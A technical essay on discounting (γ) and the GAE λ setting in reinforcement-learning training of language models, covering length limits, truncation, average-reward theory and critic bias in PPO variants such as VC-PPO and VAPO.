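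*PAEC* (2026) trained models with a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses exceeded it at first, but this share fell during training, which the paper attributes to the policy adapting to the available length. The pressure to fit within the limit is strongest on hard problems. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trained models on logic puzzles, the limit initially cut off 90% of responses to hard problems and 25% of those to easy ones, so at most a tenth of the attempts at hard problems could earn a positive reward.

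Truncation gives no incentive for brevity when responses are well below the length limit. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that answers to simple questions grew longer during training even when the model already answered them correctly at the first attempt. The undiscounted reward does not change with this growth, so something else must cause it, for example how the update averages over tokens. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally. A tight limit, by contrast, can act as a length penalty. *DLER* (2025) found that giving zero reward beyond a target length was competitive with more complicated penalties and took less training time because generation stops at the target.

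A deadline can also change how much risk is worthwhile. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) describes a simulated driver stuck behind a queue of cars, nine positions from an exit. Staying in the queue had a 50% chance of advancing the car, while overtaking had an 80% chance of advancing it and a 10% chance of a crash. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to adapt its choice to that time and to its distance from the exit. An agent without this information could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position. The paper concludes that if the limit is part of the task, the state has to include the remaining time, although elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. A language model has access to the text it has written so far, so under a fixed limit it can in principle learn when to hurry.

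For a model near the length limit, guessing is the risky action. If truncated and wrong answers both score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, compared with 0 for running over. *GRPO-LEAD* warns that this incentive can produce ambiguous or incomplete answers that raise measured accuracy but lower precision. It scores wrong answers −1, so a guess has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This penalty deters guessing only if running over scores better than −1. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores wrong answers 0 and overlong ones −1, which makes even a poor guess better than running over. It penalizes overlong answers because repetition made about 10% of its model's outputs abnormally long.

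If the deployed model can write longer answers than the training limit allows, scoring truncated answers 0 is misleading, since some of them would have been correct. To address this problem, Pardo and colleagues distinguish episodes that end by themselves from those that the training setup interrupts, and add the critic's discounted prediction of the later return to the interrupted ones. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The method depends on reliable predictions, and for a truncated answer, the critic would have to predict from unfinished reasoning whether the result would have been correct.

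Without a critic, a common alternative is to mask truncated responses, which means leaving them out of the update. Training still favours shorter answers, because a correct answer earns a reward only if it finishes within the limit. It can also favour running over the limit, because a masked response avoids the negative weight that a finished wrong answer would receive. The net effect may therefore depend on the limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that masking led to longer responses with a limit of 20,000 tokens and shorter ones with a limit of 8,000.

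*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking truncated responses with giving them a negative reward, in a training stage with a 32,000-token limit. The model trained with the negative reward produced shorter answers and scored between 1.2 and 2.9 points higher on the four reported measures. It still led on all four when both models could use 64,000 tokens at test time, though on one by only 0.3 points. According to the paper, negative rewards for truncated responses can add considerable noise to training, so the result at 32,000 tokens may not carry over to a limit that cuts off many more answers.

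## Whether to discount at all

Any γ below 1 changes which answer lengths training favours, so a developer needs a reason to use one. Sometimes the reason comes from the task. If the rewards are payments, later ones are worth less, and an interest rate of i per step corresponds to γ = 1/(1+i). Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount artificial when the task gives no such reason and the developer adds the discount as part of the solution method.

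In text generation, the discount is almost always artificial. At 5% interest a year and 50 tokens per second, γ would be about 0.99999999997 per token, which makes no practical difference over a single answer. Users dislike waiting and computation costs money, but the general arguments for discounting don't depend on either fact, and most of them come from tasks that never end.

### Finite sums and convergence

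Discounting keeps the return finite in an endless task, but a response with a length limit doesn't need it for that purpose. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, the return can't exceed 1 even without a length limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a second mathematical advantage for endless tasks, which is that discounting guarantees the convergence of dynamic programming. The standard example is value iteration, which computes the best achievable value of every state by repeated sweeps. It starts from arbitrary guesses v(s), and each sweep replaces them with

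(Bv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Take two sets of guesses, v and w, and write ‖v − w‖ for their largest difference in any state. Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference between their terms, and the immediate rewards cancel. Therefore

|(Bv)(s) − (Bw)(s)| ≤ γ · maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) · |v(s′) − w(s′)| ≤ γ‖v − w‖

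A sweep leaves the true optimal values unchanged, so substituting them for w shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

At γ = 1, the bound no longer guarantees progress. Suppose two states always lead to each other and give no reward, so both have a true value of 0. If the initial guesses are 1 and 0, they swap at every sweep and never converge.

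Convergence gives no reason to discount in text generation, because every token makes the text longer and no state recurs. Under a length limit, k sweeps of value iteration give exact values for every text within k tokens of the limit, even at γ = 1. Running these sweeps over all possible texts is infeasible, however, and PPO and GRPO do not use value iteration.

Interpreting γ as a constant chance of surviving each step does not justify discounting for a model writing an answer, because the writing is not interrupted at random in that way.

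### Consistent choices over time

The shape of the discount also matters, because some shapes can make an agent reverse its choice without learning anything new. Let D(k) be the weight of a reward k steps away. The choice between a smaller reward after k steps and a larger one after k+1 depends on the ratio D(k+1)/D(k). As time passes, both rewards come closer and k falls to 0. If the ratio changes along the way, the agent may reverse its choice.

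An agent with the hyperbolic discount D(k) = 1/(1+k), where k is the delay in steps, chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.5 that arrives one step later. When the smaller reward is 10 steps away, the discounted values are 0.091 and 0.125, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the values are 1 and 0.75, so the agent takes the smaller one.

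The ratio must be the same at every delay to rule out such reversals for all rewards. If we call this ratio γ, then D(k) = γᵏ. The economist Robert Strotz made this argument for exponential discounting in the 1950s.

The argument rules out non-exponential discounting, but it does not require γ to be below 1. With γ = 1, the ratio is also constant, so an agent that counts all rewards equally never reverses its plans out of impatience. A fixed length limit does not cause reversals either, because the deadline stays at the same point in the sequence as the model approaches it. The best action may still depend on the time left. Dewanto and Gallagher's example is a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

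### Noise in the returns

The case for discounting is stronger when the agent has to learn from limited data. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps brings a reward with independent noise of variance 1. The undiscounted return then has a variance of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the noise from k steps away adds only γ²ᵏ to the variance, and the total is about 50. But discounting also introduces bias, because the update ignores most of what an action causes more than a few hundred steps later. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, the variance rises and the bias falls as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) grows.

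With one terminal reward, noise does not accumulate over the steps in this way. The undiscounted return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1−p), which is at most 0.25 however long the sequence is. Discounting can add variance. Suppose a model always answers correctly and uses either 2,000 or 8,000 tokens with equal probability. At γ = 1, the return is always 1. At γ = 0.9999, it is 0.82 or 0.45, and the difference in length accounts for all of its standard deviation of 0.18.

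Discounting can still make the update less noisy by shrinking the terms for early tokens in the sum over tokens. At γ = 1, every token of a long correct answer gets the same return, including tokens that contributed nothing. Discounting helps only if the early tokens matter little, but in a mathematical proof the choice of method may come in the first hundred tokens.

*Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) relies on this effect. It trains models of up to 2.7 billion parameters with PPO at γ = 0.95 per token, and justifies the discount as a way to make training more stable by reducing the reward applied to tokens at the start. At this γ, a token 100 tokens before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward.

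Unstable training may also need a different remedy. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected that a core cause was the number of possible actions, since a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Their method restricts the choice at each step to the more probable tokens, and it was more stable than PPO in their tests.

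### Errors in a learned model

A short horizon can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the environment. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount γeval defines the goal, and the agent uses the guidance discount γ to compute a policy. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, then computes the best policy for this estimated model under γ. They evaluate that policy in the true environment under γeval.

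γ controls how many policies the agent is in effect choosing from. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal (provided there are no ties). As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions, and none drop out. With S states and A actions, the number eventually reaches at least A^(S−2), provided that the agent can't earn the maximum reward in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that only fits the noise in a small sample.

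Writing N for the number of policies that can be optimal at γ and Rmax for the largest possible reward, their bound on the loss, which holds with probability at least 1−δ, is

loss ≤ Rmax · (γeval − γ) / ((1−γeval)(1−γ)) + 2Rmax/(1−γ)² · √( log(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from optimizing with the wrong discount factor, and it is zero when γ = γeval. The second is the loss from estimation errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ therefore gives the lowest bound, and this γ increases with n.

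Their experiments agreed with the prediction. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, set γeval to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded sequences of 10 steps. A guidance discount below 0.99 could produce a better policy, and larger values tended to work better as the data increased.

Little of this applies to a language model writing an answer. The transition rule appends a token to the text, so it needs no estimation. The reward model may well be inaccurate, but γ scales its final score and any error in that score by the same factor, so discounting does not help to tell good answers from bad ones. The bound also gives no guarantee for an undiscounted goal, because its first term grows without limit as γeval approaches 1 for any fixed γ below 1.

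Distinguishing the two discount factors is still useful, because a developer can train with γ below 1 and judge the result by undiscounted accuracy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the discount should ideally come from the task, but that neural networks generally perform more stably with lower values than with γ = 1, even if the objective includes no discounting. For language models, γ below 1 would then be a setting to test, like a learning rate.

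### Average reward in tasks without end

The designer of a task rarely wants to maximize the discounted sum. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can run a printer loop, which earns 1 per step on average, or a mail loop, which earns 2. With standard discounted learning, the agent chooses the printer loop at any γ below about 0.80.

Loops of the following kind produce exactly this threshold. Let the printer loop take 5 steps and pay 5 at the end, and let the mail loop take 10 steps and pay 20. From the start, their discounted values are

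5γ⁴ / (1−γ⁵) and 20γ⁹ / (1−γ¹⁰)

Dividing the second by the first gives 4γ⁵/(1+γ⁵), which exceeds 1 only if γ⁵ is above 1/3, or γ is above about 0.803. A designer who wants the most reward over a long working life would choose the mail loop, whatever the value of γ.

The natural measure of performance in a continuing task is the average reward per step. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time a policy spends in state s, r(s) the average reward it earns there, and P(s′|s) the probability that it moves from s to s′. The average reward is r̄ = Σ d(s)·r(s).

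Now suppose that somebody insists on discounting but judges each policy by its discounted value v(s) averaged over the states it actually visits, J = Σ d(s)·v(s). The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) · v(s′)

Averaging both sides over the visited states gives

J = r̄ + γ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s) · v(s′)

In the long run, the policy moves into each state as often as it occupies it, so Σₛ d(s)·P(s′|s) = d(s′). The double sum is therefore J again, and

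J = r̄ + γJ, which means J = r̄/(1−γ)

Discounting multiplies the score of every policy by the same number, so γ has no effect on the ranking.

This seems to contradict the example of the two loops, where γ determined the choice. The difference lies in which states count. At γ = 0.7:

| Loop | Average reward per step | Discounted value at the start | Discounted value averaged over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
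| 5 steps, pays 5 | 1 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| 10 steps, pays 20 | 2 | 0.83 | 6.67 |

The mail loop's reward is furthest away at the start of the loop. Averaging the discounted value over the whole loop also includes the states just before the reward, and the mail loop then comes out ahead by exactly the ratio of the average rewards. Common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising this average, so γ does affect which action they choose.

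Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) extend this objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. In continuing tasks, a policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state independently. A neural network can't represent every combination of choices, because changing its parameters affects many states at once. Suppose a network can represent only two policies, and that in two states the first has values of 1 and 3, while the second has values of 2 and 2. Neither policy is better in both states, so neither is optimal under this definition. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so the policies can always be ranked.

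Naik and colleagues also reject moving γ towards 1 as a fix. Above some threshold for γ, the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward, but the threshold depends on the environment's unknown dynamics, and algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how large the values become with an environment whose average reward is 7. At γ = 0.99, every state has a base value of 700, and a critic has to learn this common amount as well as the differences between states.

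If a policy can end up in separate groups of states that it never leaves, its average reward depends on which group it enters. The theory of discounted values needs no assumptions about such groups, which Dewanto and Gallagher count among its advantages.

### Why the derivation fails for episodes that end

The derivation requires a process that never ends. An episode can be turned into one by adding a final state in which the agent stays and earns nothing. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy then has an average reward of 0, because a finite total reward is averaged over infinitely many steps. The equation J = r̄/(1−γ) still holds, but both sides are 0 however good or bad the policy is.

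Alternatively, each answer could lead straight to the next prompt in an endless stream. The average reward is then the success rate divided by the average answer length, or reward per token. The derivation holds if discounting continues from one answer into the next, so that the first token of an answer also gets credit for later, unrelated answers. But actual training stops the return at the end of each answer, which amounts to a discount factor of γ within an answer and 0 between answers. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) notes that the argument does not extend to discounts that vary with the transition. The step that turned the double sum back into J fails because values before the boundary no longer include rewards after it.

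The two policies compared earlier illustrate the effect. One is correct 60% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens, and the other is correct 66% of the time and uses 5,000. For a policy with success rate p and fixed length T, the return averaged over its tokens is p·(1−γᵀ)/((1−γ)·T), or p at γ = 1.

| Measure | 60% at 1,000 tokens | 66% at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over tokens, γ = 1 | 0.600 | 0.660 |
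| Average return over tokens, γ = 0.9999 | 0.571 | 0.519 |
| Reward per token in an endless stream | 0.00060 | 0.00013 |

The ranking now depends on γ even though the average covers all visited states. Reward per token can't replace the success rate either, because it favours the short policy far more strongly than discounting does.

The objection of Naik and colleagues does not apply to such episodes, as they acknowledge, because the sum of rewards over an episode gives every policy a single number. They reject the discounted value of the starting state as an objective for continuing tasks because the agent may never return to that state. A language model starts afresh from a prompt for every answer, so its average return over the prompts is a sensible objective at any γ. Discounted training on answers is therefore a well-defined optimisation problem, but it maximises something other than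 accuracy.

Naik and colleagues add that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only" and call for methods designed for continuing tasks. That description might fit an agent that works for weeks and receives many rewards along the way, but it hardly fits a single answer scored at the end.

### When an undiscounted problem is well posed

Without discounting, even a very simple problem can lack a definite solution. Suppose that an agent can either finish now for a reward of 1 or wait a step and face the same choice again. If v is the value of this state, the rule for optimal values says that

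v = max(1, γv)

Suppose an agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives no reward and leaves it in the same state. The optimal value v of that state satisfies v = max(1, γv). At γ = 0.9, the only solution is v = 1. At γ = 1, every v of 1 or more is a solution, so the equation does not determine the value. Even with the correct value, v = 1, waiting looks as good as finishing at every step, and an agent that always waits never receives the reward.

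Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise. If the number of steps is limited, the undiscounted return is finite and an optimal policy exists, as long as the agent can observe how much time it has left. At the last step the agent must finish or get nothing, so the optimal value there is 1, and working backwards gives 1 for every earlier step. The agent may still be indifferent about when to finish.

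Episodes need no fixed length limit if the chance of ending within the next N steps is always at least some ε > 0. The average length is then at most N/ε, so bounded rewards have a finite expected sum. In 1991, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave weaker conditions for stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. At least one policy must reach the goal with probability 1, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite cost from some starting state. The waiting agent violates the second condition because waiting forever has zero total cost. If each wait had a cost c > 0, the equation would become v = max(1, v − c), and v = 1 would again be the only solution.

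A language model gives the end token some probability after every text, but this probability can become tiny when the text starts to repeat itself. In practice, the length limit guarantees that answers end.

### The case for γ = 1 in language models

With a length limit and a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted return is the success rate, so training maximises the same quantity that an accuracy test measures. With γ below 1, the return depends on both accuracy and length, and the developer has to choose how to weigh them because the task doesn't determine the weighting. If a reward model replaces the verifier, the expected undiscounted return is the average score, which is also what the developer set out to raise.

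Setting γ = 1 therefore describes the goal well when only correctness matters. Training may still be inefficient, however, because the credit assigned to early tokens can be noisy.

### How the convention spread

The convention of not discounting goes back at least to early work on human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO. They specified only a few settings, including γ = 1, and left most of the others at their defaults. In their style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote exactly 24 more, and human judges compared the continuations for positive sentiment or vivid description.

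Discounting would have changed the balance between the score and the KL penalty, although it could not have favoured short continuations, because all of them had the same length. Ziegler and colleagues define the reward for the whole response as the reward model's score minus this penalty, which is a sum over tokens. If PPO subtracts the penalty token by token, the rewards add up to the intended total only at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the return from the first token would include 79% of the final score but all of that token's own penalty.

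Answers have since grown from 24 tokens to tens of thousands, and γ = 1 is still the default. Yang and colleagues cite InstructGPT and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that the standard formulation, which includes γ = 1, works in practice. They do not conclude that it is the best choice and suggest studying how a γ below 1 interacts with explicit length rewards.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons. It used PPO to train Gemma 2 on the model's own feedback instead of human ratings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 87.1% at γ = 1 and 88.1% at γ = 0.98. On the easier MultiArith problems, it was 98.5% and 98.8%. Chance could produce gaps this small on a test of 1,000 problems, so the result doesn't establish that discounting helps, but it does show that a steep discount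 can be harmless on short problems. At γ = 0.98, the first token of a 150-token answer receives only 5% of the final reward. At 1,000 tokens, it would receive less than a millionth of a percent, so the comparison can't support using the same γ for long reasoning.

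## Setting γ and λ when training with a critic

PPO with a critic has two settings, γ and λ, that can make a distant reward count less. Most developers leave γ at 1, but Fatemi and colleagues note that developers often combine this with λ = 0.95. Over a long answer, this λ reduces the weight of the final reward far more steeply than a γ of 0.999 would.

### Generalised advantage estimation

GAE estimates the advantage from the critic's one-step errors. The error at step t is

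δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the return that the critic predicts from the text at step t, and V is 0 once the response has ended. With a terminal reward and γ = 1, every error before the last is simply the change in the critic's prediction after one more token.

If we add up k of these errors, each discounted by its delay, the predictions in between cancel:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1)δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = Rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1)Rₜ₊ₖ + γ^k V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

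A small k relies mostly on the critic, and a large k mostly on observed rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average over all k with weights (1−λ)λ^(k−1), which simplifies to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, Âₜ = δₜ. At λ = 1, all later predictions cancel and Âₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ), the observed return minus the critic's prediction.

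The weights depend only on the product γλ, but γ also appears inside each error and determines what the critic learns to predict. With γ below 1, GAE estimates a discounted advantage, however good the critic is. λ does not change what the critic learns to predict, and if the critic is exact, λ does not change the average estimate either. An exact critic predicts the policy's average return from each state, so the errors after δₜ average zero and including them adds only noise.

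Schulman and colleagues conclude that γ < 1 biases the update relative to the undiscounted goal however accurate the critic is, while λ < 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because lowering λ introduced less bias than lowering γ.

### How far the final reward reaches

At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error at the end of a response shrinks to 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of its size by the time it reaches a token 100 steps earlier. It halves every 13.5 tokens.

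Whether this matters depends on the critic. Suppose a model writes a correct 1,000-token answer, picks the right method at token 300, and receives a reward of 1 at the end. A good critic might predict a return of 0.5 before that token and 0.9 after it, while a poor critic might predict 0.5 throughout.

| Token | Good critic, λ = 1 | Good critic, λ = 0.95 | Poor critic, λ = 1 | Poor critic, λ = 0.95 |
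|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

With the good critic, λ = 0.95 gives most of the credit to token 300 and almost none to token 200. The same λ with the poor critic gives the credit to the last few dozen tokens and none to the choice of method.

λ can also prevent a poor critic from improving. PPO code commonly trains the critic towards the target Âₜ + V(sₜ). At λ = 1, this target is the observed return. At λ = 0.95, the observed reward makes up only 0.6% of the target 100 steps before the end, and the critic's own later predictions supply the rest. Information about whether the answer was right then needs many updates to travel back to the early tokens.

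### A collapse in answer length

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used λ = 0.95 and initialised the critic from a reward model, both common choices. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

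The verifier did not reward answers for their length, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were biased upwards, more so for earlier tokens. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. When used as the critic, it therefore predicted too low a return for early text and raised its prediction as the answer neared completion. Each rise counted as a positive error, even if the token had contributed nothing.

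Yuan and colleagues infer that the model came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote less. This explanation is incomplete, because a bias shared by all possible next tokens cancels out on average, as a baseline does. The bias can affect length only if it differs between ending the answer and continuing it.

With λ below 1, a critic's bias can change how long a model's responses are. Suppose that a model is right half the time whether it stops at token 500 or continues to token 1,300. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, the true value is 0 in both cases. The critic predicts −0.8 at token 500, and its prediction rises by 0.001 per token until it reaches 0. If the model stops at token 500, the end token has an average advantage of 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. If it continues, the next token has an advantage of only about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 at λ = 0.95, because GAE gives little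 weight to rises more than a few dozen tokens ahead. Training therefore makes stopping more probable. At λ = 1, both choices have an average advantage of 0.8, and the bias cancels if the loss weights all tokens equally.

By the same calculation, if the critic instead predicts too high a return, the end token gets a large negative advantage and the other tokens get a small negative one, so answers grow longer.

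### Value pretraining and separate λ

Yuan and colleagues made two changes, and called the result VC-PPO:

- **Value pretraining.** They froze the policy, sampled answers from it and trained the critic on the observed returns (λ = 1) before starting PPO. The critic's loss first fell quickly, which they interpret as the predictions reaching the right range, and then slowly, as the critic learned which tokens help.
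- **Separate λ.** During PPO, they kept λ = 1 for the critic's targets and used λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. A single terminal reward doesn't accumulate noise over the steps, so the critic can learn from the full return, while the policy update still benefits from less noise.

They also claim that an arbitrary critic adds no further bias to the policy update. But their derivation removes only the subtracted prediction V(sₜ). When λ < 1, the estimate still includes the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions can still bias the update.

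The paper reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 on AIME, a US mathematics competition, but the two scores do not seem to come from the same conditions. With a context of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6 and VC-PPO scored 41.9. VC-PPO's highest score in the paper's tables, 48.8, came with a context of 16,000 tokens. GRPO scored lower than VC-PPO at both lengths, with 35.8 at 8,000 tokens and 38.9 at 16,000.

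With the critic's λ fixed at 1 and a context of 8,000 tokens, the policy's λ had a large effect:

| Policy's λ | Share of a terminal error left after 100 tokens | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 41.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 29.4 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend a policy λ from 0.95 up to, but not including, 1.

The run without separate λ values also scored 29.4 on AIME, and three of its four reported scores match those of the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the tables do not show how much λ = 0.95 harms a pretrained critic. They also contain no run that omits only the pretraining, but they do include runs with different lengths of it. After 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining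 may have overfitted the critic.

### A λ that depends on length

The same group's next method fills these gaps. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined value pretraining and separate λ with five other changes to PPO, again on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with γ = 1. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a method without a critic. Three repeats all peaked between 60 and 61. They then removed one change at a time:

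| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Fixed λ instead of one that depends on length | 45 |
| No separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| No value pretraining | 11 |
| Standard PPO | 5 |

Without pretraining, answers collapsed as they had under standard PPO. The other four changes each accounted for 5 to 14 points, so the critic's initialization and its λ mattered most.

*VAPO* sets the policy's λ separately for each response. The GAE weights add up to about 1/(1−λ), and the method makes this sum proportional to the response length l:

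1/(1−λ) = αl, so λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Below 20 tokens the formula gives a negative λ, so an implementation needs a lower limit.

This rule makes the terminal error fade over a fixed share of the response rather than a fixed number of tokens. In a long response, about 37% of the error remains at the point 5% of the length before the end, 0.7% at a quarter of the length before the end, and about two billionths at the first token. The advantages for most of the response therefore still depend on the critic, which may explain why removing the pretraining hurt performance so much more than holding λ constant.

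### Training at γ = λ = 1

A developer can also avoid this dependence by setting both γ and λ to 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, training Qwen2.5 models using PPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on the same base model, and needed about a tenth of the training steps.

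Hu and colleagues started their critic from the base model with a randomly initialised output layer, and they describe no pretraining for it. A bad critic is less harmful at λ = 1 because the advantage is the observed return minus a baseline, so poor predictions make the update noisier but hardly bias it. They also collected 64 answers to each of 128 prompts per step, and averaging over such a large batch reduces noise.

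In their comparison, the training reward rose more slowly with λ = 0.95, and answer length became unstable. Yuan and colleagues instead got their worst results among four policy settings at λ = 1, but they had pretrained their critic, so the policy could rely more on the critic's predictions. The best λ for the policy probably depends on how accurate the critic is and how many answers each update averages over.

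Hu and colleagues also report that γ below 1 shortened answers and made it hard to improve final performance. They don't say which values they tried, so a γ very close to 1 might not have these effects.

### The case for λ below 1

Fatemi and colleagues recommend λ < 1 for both stability and control over length. They support this with a theorem about the average PPO loss of a response with T tokens and a terminal reward r at γ = 1. Let R be the last one-step error, which is r minus the critic's final prediction, and let ε be an upper limit on the size of all earlier errors. The loss is then proportional to

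−R / (T(1−λ)) + O(ε/(1−λ)) if λ < 1

−R + O(εT/2) if λ = 1

where O(…) marks a term that grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. The main terms are easy to derive. The last error enters the advantages of the tokens before it with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to about 1/(1−λ) in a long response. Averaging over the response divides this by T. At λ = 1, all T weights are 1, and the length cancels.

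If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the main term is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative. When the reward is positive, the loss is more negative for a shorter response, so they conclude that PPO favours shorter ones.

The theorem supports these conclusions only if the critic's earlier errors are tiny, because the main term exceeds the bound on the error term only if ε is below |R|/T. For R = −0.5 and T = 10,000 tokens, that threshold is 0.00005.

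#### Loss levels and updates

The optimiser computes the update from sampled responses whose lengths are already fixed, and it can only change token probabilities. A low loss on long responses therefore doesn't imply that the update makes them more likely. If the loss sums over tokens, adding a constant to every advantage changes the loss but not the expected update, because the constant acts like a baseline.

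In the experiment on four unsolvable problems, every answer earned −0.5. If the critic still predicts 0 and λ = 0.95, the end token has an advantage of −0.5, while a token 100 steps earlier has an advantage of −0.003. The gradient update therefore makes ending less probable at the points where answers ended, but hardly discourages the earlier tokens that continued the answers. Answers should grow longer as a result, as Fatemi and colleagues observed. This effect should be temporary because it results from the critic's prediction being too high.

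Dividing each response's loss by its length gives every token in a long failed answer less weight than a token in a short one, so training discourages long failures less strongly. This happens even at λ = 1. *VAPO* avoids it by giving all tokens in a batch equal weight.

The experiment can't separate these causes. Fatemi and colleagues treat the correlation between rising length and falling loss as direct evidence that minimising loss causes the increase in length. But the loss would also fall if the critic learned to predict −0.5 while length stayed the same. They argue that a penalty for departing from the critic's previous predictions keeps its predictions between 0 and the true return. Such a penalty slows learning but does not stop it, because the previous predictions also move towards the true return.

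#### Solvable problems and instability at λ = 1

On solvable problems, a critic that starts near 0 underestimates the return, so λ < 1 should favour shorter answers. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight such problems. The average length of its responses on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. In a similar run on four problems, answers also became shorter at λ = 1, though this took many more steps, so λ can't explain all of the shortening. Part of it may come from the reward, which was −1 for a response without a boxed answer and so discouraged running into the length limit.

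Fatemi and colleagues also found that the critic's targets at λ = 1 grew exponentially on the unsolvable problems, although the reward stayed at −0.5. This is puzzling because with γ = λ = 1 and only a terminal reward, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the target Âₜ + V(sₜ) equals −0.5 whatever the critic predicts. The growth suggests another cause, such as additional rewards at each token or an error in the code. The theorem's error term at λ = 1 is also only an upper bound. If the critic's predictions stay within a fixed range, the average advantage does too, and the error can't keep growing with T.

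#### Where the two papers conflict

At λ = 0.95, Yuan and colleagues saw answers get shorter, while Fatemi and colleagues saw answers to unsolvable problems get longer. These findings are compatible because the critic predicted too low a return in Yuan's experiments and probably too high a return in Fatemi's. Both papers favour λ < 1 for the policy.

Yuan and colleagues train the critic at λ = 1 because the final reward otherwise hardly reaches early tokens, but Fatemi and colleagues report unstable targets at that setting. The evidence for λ = 1 is stronger because it includes large training runs by two groups. The reports of instability come from runs on four problems and are inconsistent with how the target is calculated.

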